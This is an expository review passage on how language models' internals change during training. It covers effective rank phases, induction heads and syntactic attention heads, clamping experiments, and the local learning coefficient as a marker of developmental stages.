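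Pythia's accuracy hardly changed after step 2,000, but its internal features did. Many of the most important features were present at both that checkpoint and the last one, while others mattered at only one of the two. However, accuracy was already above 90%, which left little room for improvement, and the probabilities behind it may have kept changing. Because the crosscoder had no checkpoint between the two, it can't show whether the features changed during a short transition or over the rest of training.

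Many of BLOOM's early features, apart from punctuation detectors, worked for a single language. Bayazit and colleagues compared the ten most important features for each language and found more overlap at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, especially among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Overlap among these languages had dipped slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the others.

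Some published features complicate the account of separate languages merging over time. A detector for relative pronouns in five languages has shares of 0.35, 0.32 and 0.32 at BLOOM's three checkpoints, so it seems to have been already important at 6 billion tokens. But it may not have detected all five languages that early. People label a feature from the text that activates it most, and its activation combines all the checkpoints, so the label would not show whether the feature responded only to English at first.

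### Counting the directions in use

Effective rank needs no labels at all. Put the representations of many inputs into a matrix, with one row per input and one column per hidden unit, and subtract each column's average. Singular value decomposition then gives a list of independent directions and a singular value *σ* for each, which measures how much the representations vary along it. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values:

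$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Singular values of (1, 1, 1, 1) give *p* = 0.25 for each direction, an entropy of ln 4 and an effective rank of 4. For (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the first direction has *p* = 0.77 and the others have 0.077 each. The entropy is 0.79, so the effective rank is about 2.2, although the ordinary rank is still 4.

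*PEIRA* (2026), which applies the measure to image networks, uses this definition. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. Squaring gives the largest direction more weight and lowers the effective rank of the second example to 1.18, so figures from the two definitions are not comparable.

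Li and colleagues also fit a power law to the eigenvalues, in which the *i*-th largest is proportional to *i*<sup>−α</sup>. With a decay exponent α of 1, the second eigenvalue is half the first, and with α = 2 it is a quarter. With four directions, the effective rank would be 3.5 in the first case and 2.4 in the second. One advantage of the exponent is that it does not change with the width of the network. But when the eigenvalues follow a power law, a rise in α and a fall in effective rank describe the same change, so they are not independent evidence for it.

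### Three geometric phases in language models

Li and colleagues measured the last layer's representation of the last token in 15,000 pieces of web text, at successive checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2 models. The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank went down, up and down again:

- In the *warm-up* phase, it collapsed quickly. An early checkpoint of the OLMo-2 model with 7 billion weights produced repetitive text that ignored its context.
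- In the *entropy-seeking* phase, it grew to two or three times its earlier value while the decay exponent fell.
- In the *compression-seeking* phase, variation concentrated in the leading directions again, so the rank fell and the exponent rose.

The sequence appeared in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and in OLMo-2. The larger OLMo-2 model showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training, so the sequence may not always end after three phases. The warm-up phase coincided with the rise in the learning rate, so the learning-rate schedule may have helped produce it.

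The researchers associated the two later phases with different abilities. They compared the probabilities that each Pythia model and a simple lookup model gave to the answers in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The lookup model searches the training text for the longest match to the preceding words and counts what came next. In about 89% of cases, the match was five tokens or shorter. Agreement between the two models rose during the entropy-seeking phase, peaked near its end and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved in both phases, but accuracy on TriviaQA rose mostly during compression.

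Li and colleagues conclude that the models learn short word patterns while the rank expands and long-range dependencies while it contracts. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. Trivia questions are short, and answering them without a reference text depends largely on stored facts, so better answers are not good evidence that the models use long contexts. The sudden improvement may also be partly due to scoring whole answers as right or wrong.

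SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with rank in every model compared, with coefficients from −0.62 to −0.89. But accuracy improved both while the rank was growing and while it was shrinking. The negative correlation must therefore come mainly from the later checkpoints, and it doesn't show that compression caused the improvement.

When Li and colleagues kept only the ten largest directions of the billion-parameter Pythia model, SciQ accuracy fell from 0.838 to 0.225, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 0.849. They take this as a reason to measure the whole spectrum. The result also raises a further doubt, because the directions with the most influence on effective rank were not the ones needed for this task.

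### A toy model of expansion and compression

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases without a transformer or language data, in a small linear classifier trained with cross-entropy loss. The singular values of its representations grow at a rate proportional to their current size, much as the modes do in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues. The model first aligns its representations with the output weights and separates the frequent classes. The representations then spread out as predictions for those classes become more confident. When the model starts to separate the rare classes, it has no spare directions and puts most of the new information into the strongest existing direction, so the effective rank falls.

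Compression disappeared when all classes were equally common, or when the representation had almost as many dimensions as there were classes. Neither is true of a language model, because some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the width of the last layer. With squared error in place of cross-entropy, the rank rose and then levelled off. The toy model shows that unequal class frequencies and a narrow representation, trained with cross-entropy, can be enough to produce the sequence. But it has no attention or nonlinear layers, so it can't establish that large models compress for the same reason.

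### Tests from 2026

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained four models with 254 million weights on about 100 billion tokens of text. One started from random weights, and the other three had first trained on symbolic data such as logical derivations or sorting tasks. In all four, the effective rank rose and then fell, in line with the two later phases, although the turning points differed between groups of layers. They do not report an initial collapse, but they could have missed a short one because their checkpoints are 2,000 steps, or nearly 400 million tokens, apart.

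The model that had trained on logical derivations compressed the most. It also scored highest on 17 simple language tasks, averaging 87.4% against 77.3% for the model that started from random weights. Changing the initial training changed both rank and ability, which is more informative than a correlation between them over time. But it doesn't show that the change in rank caused the change in ability, because the logic data could have affected each separately, and each condition had only one full run.

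*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) applied the same measure to models trained on time series. A model trained from random weights showed the collapse and the expansion, but one already trained on language seemed to skip the collapse. If both runs used the same learning-rate schedule, the schedule alone cannot explain the collapse.

In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) counted directions with a different measure, the participation ratio, which is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. They computed it over the tokens within each document at 19 checkpoints of a 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model and found a pattern resembling the fall and recovery of effective rank.

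Song and colleagues also combined this count with a measure of how easily one can tell documents apart, and marked out the region where the deep layers of eight other trained models lie. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of the Pythia model's deep-layer states inside that region jumped from almost none to the vast majority. A smooth movement across the region's boundary could produce such a jump, but a second, continuous measure also dropped abruptly in the same interval. It tracks how far the change from one layer to the next continues in the same direction. They call this a phase transition and compare it with the formation of induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue repeated sequences. The result comes from only one model size, so it can't establish a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

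### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Language models usually go through further training after they have learned to predict text. Li and colleagues tracked the effective rank of Tülu 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, through three stages of this training. The rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, and during direct preference optimisation, which trains it to favour the better of two answers. It fell steadily during the last stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

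The reinforcement learning also seems to have narrowed the range of the model's solutions. Li and colleagues measured pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model's pass@16 was higher after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning than before, but its pass@256 was lower.

To see how both can be true, suppose a test has two problems and a model solves each in 8 of 512 attempts. Its pass@16 is about 0.23 and its pass@256 is above 0.99. If training makes it solve the first problem every time and the second one never, both figures become 0.5. The model is then more reliable but can no longer solve one of the problems.

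Reinforcement learning came last in this recipe, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the two earlier stages. Applying the same rewards directly to the original model would help separate them. The rank did not change direction within a stage, so the only boundaries between these phases are the points where the developers switched to a new objective.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned different checkpoints of a smaller OLMo-2 model. With longer pretraining, the fine-tuned model was better at predicting text similar to its fine-tuning data, but its loss on other conversations stopped improving or got slightly worse. They link this drop in robustness to the later checkpoints' higher effective rank. In a simple three-phase account, more pretraining should eventually lower the rank, so the higher rank is hard to reconcile with that account unless those checkpoints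 came from a later expansion.

### Beyond the last layer and the last token

Most of these rank measurements use only the last token, and Li and colleagues' main results also use only the last layer. They found the same three phases in the intermediate layers of their models, so the last layer may be enough to detect the sequence in those models. But it is not enough in general. In the time-series model that started from language training, the middle layers gained rank while the early and late layers lost it, so someone measuring only the last layer could have concluded that the whole network was compressing.

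Probes can also miss a change. In well-trained versions of AlphaZero, probes read the concepts of material, threats and imbalance best in an early block and much less well in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these concepts as intermediate results, then discards them or encodes them in a form that a linear probe can't read. Someone who probed only the last block could conclude that the network had never computed them.

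The last token's representation in the last layer is used directly to predict the next word, so its variation across texts partly reflects which words are likely to follow. Song and colleagues excluded the final block because it is so closely tied to the vocabulary. A measure based on one token per text also can't show how representations vary within a text, for example whether the model distinguishes between the people in a story.

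Rank depends on the inputs as well as the network. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* reports that as the language-trained model learned time series, its effective rank on ordinary text fell from about 165 to 25, and its predictions of text got worse.

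## Attention heads that form during language-model training

Studying attention heads can give more specific results than probes or effective rank, which describe a whole layer at once. Researchers can score a single head at every checkpoint, remove it from a trained model, or keep it from forming to see what the model then fails to learn. The best-known example is the induction head, which helps a language model continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the same text.

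### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B and, some way further on, A again. B is a good guess for the next token, and a model can make that guess by copying B from its earlier position. But in the first layer, B's key encodes only B itself, so nothing marks it as the token that followed A. Two heads in different layers solve the problem together:

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's information forward. B's representation now also encodes that A came before it.
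2. In the later layer, the induction head compares the second A with these marks. The key at B matches, so the head attends to B.
3. The induction head copies B to the current position, which raises B's probability as the next token.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including a name new to the model, but it can also cause wrong predictions. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compared a model's predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after induction heads formed. The model got better at completing "Dursleys", which recurs in the text, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

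### Two scores

Natural text is a poor test for induction heads, since a model may complete a familiar phrase from general knowledge. Researchers therefore use a sequence of *n* random tokens followed by an exact copy. The prefix-matching score of a head is

$$\mathrm{PS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} a_{i,\;i-n+1}$$

where *a*ᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position *i* to position *j*. The token at position *i* first occurred at *i* − *n*, so *i* − *n* + 1 is the position just after that first occurrence. In "cat blue seven door cat blue seven door", for example, *n* is 4, and at the second "cat" only the weight on the first "blue" counts. This version of the score, with 50 random tokens, comes from Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens repeated four times.

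The score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require that the head's output raise the probability of the token it attends to. These two conditions don't establish which circuit the head uses. In GPT-2, they saw signs of a second mechanism, in which the earlier head copies the position of the first A and the induction head attends to the position after it.

The in-context learning score measures how much a model benefits from earlier text:

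$$\mathrm{ICL} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

Here *L*₅₀₀ is the average loss on the 500th token of a text, and *L*₅₀ is the average loss on the 50th. A score of −0.4 means that the geometric mean of the correct token's probability is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th (*e*<sup>0.4</sup> ≈ 1.5). "In-context learning" often means only few-shot learning, which is picking up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, but this score covers every way in which earlier text can help prediction.

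### The 2022 study

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, with one run each. The small models had one to six layers and 200 checkpoints each. Some had only attention layers, and others also had MLP layers, which are ordinary hidden layers that process each position separately. Six larger models had 13 million to 13 billion weights but only 14 or 15 checkpoints each.

In the models with more than one layer, the size of the in-context learning score rose from below 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short window early in training and then hardly changed. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window. The loss also fell more steeply there, forming a small bump in the curve, which otherwise flattened steadily. One-layer models, which can't combine two heads in sequence, showed neither the heads nor the bump.

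The paper is inconsistent about when this happened, giving a window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the main text but roughly 1 to 3 billion for the small models in the technical details. The main text also rules out any scheduled change in training as the trigger, although the learning rate was still rising during the first 1.5 billion tokens. The small one-layer models had the same schedule and no bump, so the schedule can't be the whole explanation, but it could still have influenced the timing.

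To move the window, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma k_j + (1-\sigma)\,k_{j-1}$$

where σ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns separately for each head. The key at B now carries information about A without any help from a previous-token head, so one layer is enough. One-layer models with this change did undergo the transition, and two-layer models underwent it earlier than usual. In-context learning moved with the heads in both cases. The change might also have helped other mechanisms that depend on neighbouring tokens, so the test isn't perfectly targeted, but it is much stronger evidence than a match in timing.

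### Stronger evidence for small models than for large ones

Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time from their small models, setting each head's output to zero while leaving later heads' attention weights unchanged. In the attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all the in-context learning from the start of the transition to the end of training. For most other heads, removal increased the in-context learning score. A higher score does not always mean a better model, because a model that predicts less well from general knowledge can gain more from the context.

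They did not run these removals on the larger models. Their own grading reflects this:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Large models provide some suggestive examples. One head in the 13-billion-weight model, with a prefix-matching score of 0.85, also attended to the next word's counterpart when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another head matched invented phrases such as "purple snake" by category, with about 65% of its attention on earlier phrases in the right category. These cases show that heads which copy random tokens can also match patterns more loosely, but not how much of a large model's in-context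 learning depends on such heads.

Olsson and colleagues offer a rival explanation, that the model may first learn to combine layers in this window, which would allow induction heads and several other mechanisms to form at once. With only 15 checkpoints, separate events early in a large model's training would seem to coincide. The transition's recurrence across model sizes is also not fully independent evidence, because all models trained on a given data set read the same text in the same order. However, small models trained on a second data set, made up only of books, showed the same transition.

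### Syntactic attention in masked language models

A second case comes from BERT, a transformer trained to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. Some of its heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", one head might link "ugly" to "nests" and another "nests" to "builds". Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues call this tendency syntactic attention structure in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023).

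They measure it by treating attention as a parse of the sentence. Each head predicts that a word depends on whichever other word shares the largest attention weight with it, in either direction. For each type of relation, they keep the most accurate head, and the share of correct predictions over all relations is the unlabelled attachment score (UAS). They measure grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, which contains 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is correct if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence, so chance accuracy is 0.5.

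In three runs with different seeds, the loss fell steeply at around 20,000 to 30,000 steps. UAS rose sharply at the start of this drop, then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began to rise later, while the loss was still falling. Chen and colleagues marked each onset at the point where the curve's slope increased most. The transitions remained visible when they replaced both accuracies with continuous measures and when they plotted the curves against the size of the weights instead of the step count, which addresses several common doubts about abrupt changes.

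Across 25 BERT runs that another team had released, UAS did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy or with the loss, so comparing only finished models would not have revealed the link.

### Suppressing a structure during training

Syntactic heads form before grammatical ability appears, so the ability did not cause the heads, but this order doesn't show that the heads cause the ability. Both could result from some third change in the network, with the ability taking longer to appear. Removing the heads from a finished model doesn't resolve this, because, as Chen and colleagues argue, the rest of the network may have adapted to a structure it no longer needs, so that removing it does damage anyway. Researchers can test the two explanations by preventing the heads from forming during training. Grammatical ability would still develop if a third change causes it, but not if it depends on the heads.

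Chen and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{masked}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma_{ij}$$

The sum covers all pairs of grammatically related words, and γᵢⱼ is the largest attention weight that any head places between words *i* and *j*, added over both directions. A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it. The table shows averages over three seeds, with the loss on masked words only.

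| Treatment | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |

Permanently suppressing the structure removed the abrupt rise in grammatical ability and left the model worse off on both measures. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. "Necessary" is a little too strong, since a score of 0.62 is still above chance, and they acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. Models forced to increase the structure throughout training did about as well on BLiMP as normal ones but had a much higher loss.

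The suppressed models also paid less attention to nearby words in general, perhaps because grammatically related words are often neighbours. Some of the damage could come from this rather than from the loss of syntactic attention. A control that penalised attention between equally close but grammatically unrelated words would help to separate the two effects.

The effect of temporary suppression depended on its timing. After 3,000 steps of suppression, the syntactic heads formed sooner and more strongly than usual, and the loss was slightly lower at 100,000 steps, but the advantage had disappeared by 300,000 steps. With much longer suppression, UAS never rose suddenly, even after the penalty ended. The suppressed models also went through an early transition at about 6,000 steps, apparently towards using more distant words, and switching the penalty off during that transition produced the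 worst models. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the two strategies compete.

### Fixing parts of the induction circuit

Suppressing a structure can show that it matters, but doesn't explain why it forms so abruptly. To study this, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a method they call clamping, which gives a network parts of the finished circuit starting at the first step of training.

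The networks were two-layer, attention-only transformers. Each input consisted of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character of the same class as one of the first two. The network had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising a character's label was useless. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time because the network had learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence but not to match the characters. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

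To explain the jump, Singh and colleagues extended a toy model by Jermyn and Shlegeris (2022). In a simplified version with single numbers, the output depends on a product *abc* of three quantities that the network has to learn, with a target *s*, and gradient descent gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(s - abc)$$

with matching equations for *b* and *c*. As in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, tiny starting values produce a plateau. If *b* and *c* are fixed at 1 from the start, the equation becomes d*a*/d*t* = *s* − *a*, and *a* approaches its target exponentially from the first step. The presence or absence of a plateau therefore indicates whether the remaining parts still depend on one another.

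Singh and colleagues applied this test to the circuit around one induction head:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a fall over about 200,000 updates |
| First-layer attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a fall over about 75,000 updates |
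| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a fall over about 50,000 updates |
| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Nearly exponential fall |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |

They conclude that three parts must all work before the loss can drop: the previous-token step, matching queries to keys, and copying the label to the output. Earlier work had concentrated on the first two and treated copying as easy. Each part can improve smoothly when the others are already in place, so the loss can drop suddenly without a sudden change in any one part.

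The division between matching and copying also explains some delays in learning. When the researchers added more classes of characters, the network took longer to learn matching but not copying. Adding more labels slowed only copying. Both changes delayed the network's sudden improvement, and the loss curve alone would not have shown why.

These networks usually formed several induction heads. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet that head alone could reach 98% accuracy. Tests that remove one head at a time, such as those of Olsson and colleagues, can therefore underestimate what each head can do. Networks with a single second-layer head also learned the task, but later, so the extra heads seem to speed up learning even if the finished network could do without them.

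Singh and colleagues tested one small architecture on an artificial task. The three parts should exist in any circuit of this type, but in a large model trained on text, each may have other uses and start to form for other reasons.

### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning can fade after it forms, although Olsson and colleagues' score for it stayed roughly constant after its sudden rise. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They used a similar kind of task, but the network could succeed either by reading the answer from the sequence or by storing it in its weights. In-context learning appeared first and then gave way to stored answers, while the training loss kept falling. This happened across a range of model sizes and data sets.

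The loss alone would have shown steady progress throughout. The result depends on data that make both strategies work, so it doesn't imply that large language models lose the ability. A model can't store in advance much of what a text contains, such as the names of invented characters. However, the result does show that a mechanism can keep developing after it first appears.

### What sets the timing

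Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on web text with different batch sizes (the number of sequences per update) and context sizes (the number of tokens per sequence), and added published Pythia models. They fitted a curve to each model's prefix-matching score and took its first bend as the point where induction heads emerge. The number of updates before that point followed

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

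where *B* is the batch size and *C* the context size. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights.

With a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates for a batch of 16 and about 780 for a batch of 512. The larger batch needs fewer updates but almost nine times as much text (407 million tokens against 46 million). Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the token count is the number of updates multiplied by the batch size *B* and the context length *C*. Repeating six of the settings with two more seeds gave similar emergence points, which is better support for the formula.

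Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so induction heads should emerge after about 390 updates, between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. Song and colleagues saw an abrupt change in the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model in the same interval. This timing fits their comparison of the change with induction heads, but it can't show whether the change or the heads came first.

The formula is less accurate for the small models of Olsson and colleagues. They used sequences of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per update. For these values, the formula predicts that the transition starts after roughly 0.4 billion tokens, instead of the observed 1 to 3 billion. This may be partly because the formula ignores the learning rate, which was still well below its full value at 0.4 billion tokens. Differences in architecture and in how each team defined the start of the transition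 could also contribute.

To test the effect of repetition in the data, Aoyama and colleagues kept batch and context size fixed and varied the share of text chunks that contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply and reach a higher final level. It had no significant effect on when the rise began (ρ = −0.64, *p* = 0.12), but judging from the figures, the test covered only about seven settings, too few to exclude a moderate effect. The heads did not form at all when only 30% of the chunks had a repeated pair.

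Induction heads also failed to form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, probably because short stretches of natural text contain too few repeated pairs to make copying useful. In a comment printed with the 2022 paper, Tom Lieberum reports that models easily learned induction on synthetic data with a context of only four tokens, so a short context doesn't prevent it by itself.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a minimal task, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length would quadruple the time. In Aoyama and colleagues' formula, doubling the length instead cuts the number of updates by about 35%. One possible reason for the difference is that a longer stretch of real text contains more repetitions to learn from, while a longer context in an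 artificial task may only add more places to search.

The number of transitions also depends on the task. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) reports a single learning phase when matching and copying are enough to solve the task, but several phases of circuit formation in a broader task where the model has to infer what to do from examples.

### The 2022 claims in later work

The claim of an abrupt, early transition has held up well. In one of Aoyama and colleagues' models, the prefix-matching score, the heads' direct contribution to the output and the rank of the correct token all changed sharply at about the same time. Accuracy on repeated sequences rose slightly later, possibly in part because it counts only first-place predictions and so doesn't register a correct token's move from last place to second. The claim that the timing barely depends on model size now has better support than it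 did in 2022.

The window of a few billion tokens does not hold for all models. Aoyama and colleagues cite estimates from 64 million to 3 billion tokens, and differences in batch and context size alone could explain much of that range. Few public models can be used to check this, because the first checkpoint is often saved too late. OLMo's first checkpoint, for example, comes after four billion tokens.

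Researchers have not settled whether induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, describes causal evidence for their role from removing heads in the attention-only model. Aoyama and colleagues also point to work by Yin and Steinhardt, who attribute few-shot learning to different heads, called function vector heads. This is compatible with the 2022 result, which concerned the drop in loss over a long text. A large model could use one set of heads to continue a repeated name and another to learn a task from three worked examples.

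## Solution complexity as a marker of stages

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures the complexity of a network's current solution by how much the loss rises when all the weights move slightly. Researchers can follow it through training and find stages before they know what the network is learning, whereas a prefix-matching score can date the formation of induction heads only because researchers already know what these heads do. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs.

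### Complexity as a shrinking volume

Take a set of weights *w*\* at a local minimum of the loss, and consider all nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As the tolerance ε shrinks, so does the volume *V* that these weights fill. The LLC, written λ, is the exponent in

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

where *c* is a constant. (Some cases have an extra logarithmic factor.)

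In a network with a single weight *w* and the loss *w*², the loss is below ε when *w* is between −√ε and √ε. The width of that interval is 2ε<sup>1/2</sup>, so the exponent λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the width is 2ε<sup>1/4</sup> and λ is 1/4.

| Tolerance | Width for loss *w*² | Width for loss *w*⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 100 makes the interval for *w*² ten times narrower, but the interval for *w*⁴ only about three times narrower. One could therefore write down the weight with fewer digits for *w*⁴ and still get nearly the same loss. A solution with a low LLC is simple in this sense.

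With several weights, each weight that has its own squared term adds 1/2 to the LLC, and a weight with no effect adds nothing. A network of *d* weights, each with its own squared term, would have an LLC of *d*/2. Measures of curvature can't distinguish *w*⁴ from a completely flat loss at zero, because both have a second derivative of zero there.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Researchers use an estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced:

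$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big)$$

The average is over weights drawn with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta L(w) - \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

where *n* is the number of examples, β sets how strongly the loss counts, and κ sets how strongly the sampler is held near its starting point. The sampler begins at the checkpoint's weights. At every step it moves a little down the gradient, a little back towards the start and a little at random. If the surroundings are flat, the random moves hardly raise the loss and the estimate is low.

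When κ is zero, the estimator is exact for the two one-weight examples. The average loss is 1/(2*n*β) for *w*² and 1/(4*n*β) for *w*⁴, so the estimates are 1/2 and 1/4.

In practice κ is not zero, which lowers the estimate. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, set *n*β to 1,000 and κ to 200 for their maze-playing agents. With these values and the plain form of the sampler, the estimated LLC is 0.45 for a loss of *w*², 0.25 for 0.1*w*² and 0.05 for 0.01*w*², although the true LLC is 1/2 in all three cases. The estimate therefore undercounts gently curved directions, and estimates made with different settings are not comparable.

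A more awkward problem is that the definition applies only at a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't at one. The sampler can then find weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's, which lowers the estimate. With the same settings, a direction in which the loss falls at a constant rate of 0.01 contributes −0.5, enough to cancel a direction that should add 0.5. The estimates are therefore least trustworthy during transitions, when the loss is falling fastest.

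In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) defend the practice by citing earlier work. Lau and colleagues showed that applying the estimator to trained weights recovers the value for a nearby minimum, and Zhongtian Chen and colleagues got reliable results throughout the training of small autoencoders. In their own transformers, Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates once κ was large enough. Stable estimates can still be inaccurate, however, because a large κ weakens the effect of the curvature as well as that of the slope.

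Elliott and colleagues also had to choose settings that kept the sampler from training the agent further, drifting to weights that perform no better than a generic policy, or staying so close to the starting weights that noise hid the signal. They note that samplers with a constant step size are known to be biased even for simple bowl-shaped losses. It seems safest to use the LLC estimate to track changes within one study, and not to read much into its absolute value.

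### Why the theory predicts jumps

Singular learning theory describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights and updates these probabilities as examples arrive, rather than moving from one set of weights to the next. After *n* examples, the probability of a particular set of weights is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−*nL*), where *L* is its average loss.

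The total probability of a region around a solution then depends on two things. One is the loss at the solution itself. The other is how many nearby weights do almost as well, and "almost" here means within about 1/*n*, because a larger difference in loss would cost too much probability. The volume of those weights is proportional to *n*<sup>−λ</sup>. Multiplying the two factors and taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's formula for the free energy,

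$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

and the region with the lowest free energy gets nearly all the probability. Since *n* grows much faster than ln *n*, low loss wins in the end. With little data, a solution with a higher loss can win if it is simple enough. The preference switches when

$$\frac{n}{\ln n} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}$$

where Δλ is how much more complex the better solution is and Δ*L* is how much lower its loss is.

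In the maze experiments, regret replaces loss. The average LLC was 28 for the agents' first lasting policy and 126 for the next, a difference of 98. If the regret gap between them is 0.1, then *n*/ln *n* is 980 and *n* is about 8,900.

The switch is sudden because probability depends exponentially on free energy. The formula gives odds of more than 20,000 to 1 for the simple policy at 8,800 examples, and about 2,000 to 1 for the complex one at 9,000. With about 2% more data, almost all the probability moves from one region to another without passing through anything in between.

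### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of two transformers and used it to divide each run into stages. They placed a boundary wherever the LLC curve briefly levelled off, reasoning that the network had then settled into one kind of solution. To find these plateaus, they smoothed the curve and looked for points where its slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. They set the boundaries before searching the models for changes that matched the stages.

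One of the transformers was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million weights.

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | It learned which token tends to follow which (bigrams) |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | It began to use word positions and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads formed |
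| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads formed, and in-context learning improved |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No matching change found |

The entries rest on different kinds of evidence. At about step 900, the model's predictions came closest to those of a table of bigram frequencies. To find when the model began using positions, the researchers set the position information to zero, which raised the loss only after step 900. The attention scores of the relevant heads show the last two changes, though the previous-token scores kept rising after step 8,500. Some of the heads had begun to read from and write to the same directions before step 6,500, so the circuit had probably started to form before the stage named after it.

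The last row shows that the loss fell by almost as much after step 17,000 as it did while the induction heads were forming, so the model must have learned something that none of the chosen measures detected. Hoogland and colleagues say that they found no significant change in that stage and that their list for the other stages may be incomplete.

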